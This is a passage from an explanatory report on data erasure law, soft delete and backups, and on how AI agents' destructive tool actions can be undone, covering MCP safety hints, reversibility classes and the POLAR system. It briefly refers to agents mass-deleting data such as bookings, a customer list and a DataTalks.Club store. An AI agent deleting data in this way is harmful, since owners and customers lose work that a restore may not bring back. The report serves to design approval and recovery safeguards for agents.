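Keeping data after someone asks for its erasure doesn't necessarily break the law. The ICO accepts that an organisation may erase data from its live systems immediately but keep it in a backup until it overwrites the backup on an established schedule. Until then, the organisation must put the data "beyond use", which means not using the backup for any other purpose. It must also tell the person clearly what will happen to the data. This guidance covers backups, and a regulator might be less lenient about soft-deleted data, which staff can often restore with one command.

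The German data protection blog datenschutz notizen lists four conditions that the ICO has set for putting data beyond use. The organisation must not use the data in ways that affect the person, and must not give other organisations access to it. It must also keep the data secure and commit to deleting it permanently when that becomes possible. A recovery window with a fixed end fits this last condition well if the service doesn't allow early purges. If the service allows them, as Azure Cosmos DB does, permanent deletion is already possible, so the organisation has less reason to wait.

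EU regulators haven't settled how long organisations may keep deleted personal data in backups. In 2025, 32 of the national regulators in the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) examined how organisations handled erasure. Half of the regulators that responded raised concerns about backups, according to the EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026). Many organisations had no procedure for erasure requests in backups and waited for the backups to expire. The EDPB accepts that altering a backup may be unwise, but says regulators may need to explain what "without undue delay" means for backups. Its recommendations are not binding.

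Poland's regulator is stricter. ODO 24's *Data deletion from backups* quotes the regulator's November 2025 bulletin, which says that organisations must also delete the data from backups and should use backup systems that allow this. A locked vault that blocks every deletion for years would be hard to defend under that reading.

Some organisations have found compromises. The EDPB describes one whose software collects a person's data from all its systems when the retention period ends, moves it to a separate system that employees can't open, and permanently erases it a month later. This is effectively a one-month recovery window, and the EDPB calls it an interesting solution. Other organisations overwrite the person's details in a backup with random characters, which an immutable backup wouldn't allow.

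Storage providers reconcile recovery with erasure mainly by hiding deleted data from ordinary use and purging it on a fixed date that the customer chooses. On Google Cloud Storage, a customer who wants to erase data immediately has to turn soft delete off first, which leaves any other files deleted from the bucket in the meantime unprotected. It is safer to keep personal data in its own bucket with a short window and have a person, rather than the agent, carry out the erasures.

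Jisc's *GDPR* (2017) says that a backup needs to last only as long as the organisation takes to discover that data is missing. By that reasoning, a company that needs 111 days to notice and recover lost tax records can justify a 111-day window, but it may no longer be able to if it adds a nightly alert that reveals losses sooner. Jisc, which provides digital services to British universities, is not a regulator, and it wrote this before the GDPR took effect.

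A restore can also bring back data that a company was right to erase. After an agent's mass deletion, an owner in a hurry might undelete everything in a bucket, including files that staff removed a week earlier at a customer's request. The EDPB advises organisations to track erasure requests and reapply them to restored systems. The owner can avoid some of this work by restoring only items deleted after the agent started.

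### Restoring old data over new work

Even when the old data is intact, putting it back may not undo the mistake. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three requirements for exact restoration:

1. Someone or something has recorded the earlier state in full, either in an accessible version history or in a copy made before the action.
2. Whoever performed the action can already write that state back without another person's help.
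3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

A recovery window usually meets the first requirement for an ordinary delete. It meets the second only if the credential that can delete the data can also undelete it. The DataTalks.Club deletion did not meet the second requirement, because the owner needed AWS staff to restore the data, which took about 24 hours.

The third requirement becomes harder to meet as time passes. Suppose an agent deletes a car rental company's bookings and a customer then reserves a car that seems to be free. When the company restores the old bookings, two customers may have a claim to the same car. Someone would then have to call one of them, even though the undelete worked perfectly.

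Waghmare and Sufi tested how a restore affects later work by having an agent's tool edit text files and then trying to reverse the edit. They tried three recovery methods on four versions of the test file in four situations, for a total of 48 observations. The first method overwrote the whole file with the saved copy. The second did so only if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit. The third, a three-way merge, compared the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file, and tried to remove only the agent's changes.

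| Situation | Put back the whole file | Put it back only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody edited the file afterwards | Restored the original | Restored the original | Restored the original |
| Someone later edited another paragraph | Erased the later work | Left the file alone | Removed the agent's edit and kept the later work |
| Someone later edited the same line | Erased the later work | Left the file alone | Left the file alone |
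| No saved copy was available | Blocked the agent's edit | Blocked the agent's edit | Blocked the agent's edit |

All four versions of the file gave the same result in each case. Restoring the whole file always destroyed any later work, and a check that only compared the file with the original would have counted those restores as successful. The two more careful methods sometimes left the agent's mistake in place for a person to resolve.

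The experiments involved edits, but the same problem can arise after a deletion. Suppose an agent deletes a customer list, staff rebuild it from memory, and over the next month add 200 new customers. If the owner then restores the old list over the rebuilt one, the new customers disappear from the live file. It is safer to restore the old list under a different name, where the service allows it, and merge the two.

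Waghmare and Sufi also tested six tools for Git and SQLite, a small database program. They ran 16 scenarios with two sets of test data each, and got the same results when they repeated all the runs.

In Git, a commit saves a set of changes to a project. The documented undo command reversed an ordinary commit correctly. But when the commit completed a merge of two lines of work, the command restored the files but lost Git's record that a merge was in progress. When a colleague had made another commit after the agent's, the command undid the colleague's commit instead of the agent's, though the colleague's file stayed on disk. Adding a check for newer commits prevented this mistake by stopping the undo.

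In SQLite, dropping (deleting) a plain table undid its creation. If the table numbered its rows automatically, dropping it left behind an empty internal table. If somebody had added a row since the agent created the table, dropping the table destroyed that row, even though the database then looked exactly as it had at the start.

SQLite's rollback command could not undo the agent's change to a value because the tool had already committed it. Waghmare and Sufi could reverse the change only with a saved copy of the old value. Their reversal first checked that the row still held the agent's value, to avoid overwriting a later change.

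The researchers chose these small tests on invented data to probe particular claims about undoing. The tests show that the failures can happen, but not how often. Later edits always finished before the restore began, so the tests don't cover two people writing at the same time. They also don't cover a recovery window that expires, which limits what an owner can learn from them about soft delete.

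### Information that has already left

A recovery window cannot undo the disclosure of data. If an agent publishes a list of customers' addresses and then deletes it, an undelete returns the list to its owner, but anyone who downloaded it still has a copy. Likewise, recovering the files that Storm-0501 deleted would not have removed the group's copies.

Researchers disagree about how to classify such actions. Waghmare and Sufi treat any intended delivery to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the stored message. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, call a sent email "compensable" because the sender can follow it with a correction. A correction is enough if the email gave the wrong meeting time, but not if it leaked a password, so the stricter rule seems safer for an agent that can't reliably tell the difference.

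### What an agent can know before it deletes

An agent would ideally check how long a deletion stays reversible before it sends the command. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting AI systems to other software. A program that offers tools through MCP can attach four yes-or-no safety hints to each one. Model Context Protocol (2026), a blog post from March, lists them with the values that apply when a tool's developer doesn't set them:

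| Hint | What it tells the agent's software | Value if not set |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool changes nothing | No |
| destructiveHint | The tool's changes may destroy something | Yes |
| idempotentHint | Repeating the same call is safe | No |
| openWorldHint | The tool deals with outside systems or people | Yes |

The standard hints don't include a recovery window, so an agent can't tell from them how long it has to correct a mistake, or whether it has any time at all. Before May 2026, for example, a tool that deleted a Railway volume through the API, without the dashboard's 48-hour recovery window, would have carried the same "destructive" hint as a tool that offered that window.

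The same blog post also warns that many tools lack these hints, that a dishonest provider can label a file-deleting tool read-only, and that the hints don't enforce anything. A change list for the July 2026 version of the standard (Model Context Protocol, 2026) includes no new hints.

MCPProxy's *Deep Dive* (2026) describes a proposal to add a "reversibleHint" for tools whose effects can be undone. A yes-or-no hint would not include the length of the recovery window. A fixed number could mislead, because an administrator may change the retention period after a developer writes the hint. The agent would need to get the current setting just before deleting. The group that discusses MCP's hints lists values that change between calls among its open questions, according to Model Context Protocol.

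Waghmare and Sufi offer a more detailed system of labels. They sorted 536 tools from 20 MCP servers (programs that offer tools to agents) into five classes, each with a suggested rule for agents:

| Class | Meaning | Suggested rule for the agent | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | Changes nothing outside | Act freely | 333 |
| R1 | The agent can restore the earlier state exactly | Act, then tell someone | 31 |
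| R2 | A further step makes up for the action at a known, limited cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget | 18 |
| R3 | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | 39 |
| R4 | Nobody can reverse it or make up for it | Never act alone | 115 |

The researchers thus labelled as irreversible more than half of the 203 tools that change something. The system also has an optional field for an undo window. A company can move a tool to a lower class if it saves a copy before each action, but it must state how to restore the copy and how long the copy is kept.

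The researchers' labels disagreed with the standard hints on 118 of the 481 tools they could compare, or about a quarter. The hints were more cautious for 85 of these tools and less cautious for 33. Under the hints, 20 tools that needed approval according to the labels would have run without it, while 41 would have needed approval that the labels didn't require. Part of the problem is that the hints contain so little information. The researchers' conversion puts every destructive tool that stays within a closed system in R3, so a delete with a 90-day recovery window gets the same class as one with no window.

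The disagreements don't prove that the hints are wrong, because the labels are only drafts that the researchers wrote with AI assistance. One reviewer, Sufi himself, rated 148 of the tools. He matched the draft labels on 75 and chose a more cautious class for 67. He made 139 of his ratings by approving an AI system's suggestions in batches, so the review wasn't independent. Until other people have rated the same tools, a company should test the undo itself and not skip approval because of a label.

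Labels like these may not spare people many approvals either. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 recorded agent runs with no attempted attack on the agent. Their system would have asked for approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for a simpler rule based on whether a tool reads or writes.

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes software that looks for a way to undo each action before an agent takes it. A person first records which tools can reverse which others, and how completely. When the agent proposes an action, POLAR assembles a sequence of steps that should undo it and scores each step from 0 to 1. The sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step. For example, if the steps score 0.95, 0.9 and 0.6, the sequence scores 0.6, and POLAR blocks the action because that is below the limit of 0.8.

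POLAR can treat an action as reversible for only as long as some condition holds, so it could probably represent a recovery window that is still open. But the researchers tested it on simulated customer service for airlines, shops and phone companies, not on deleted files. It improved the agents' average task scores in eight of 18 combinations of model and business. Four of the six models did better on airline tasks, while stronger models often did worse, perhaps because POLAR blocked actions they had chosen correctly. The scores measure completed tasks, so they don't show how much harm POLAR prevented.

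Zhai and colleagues use four classes and argue that once an agent has done something irreversible, no better model or plan can bring back the options it has lost, so the remedy is to change the tools. They list deleting a file as reversible, since someone can create it again, but deleting unique data without a backup as irreversible. Soft delete makes the second kind of deletion reversible until the recovery window ends, but none of their four classes has a time limit.
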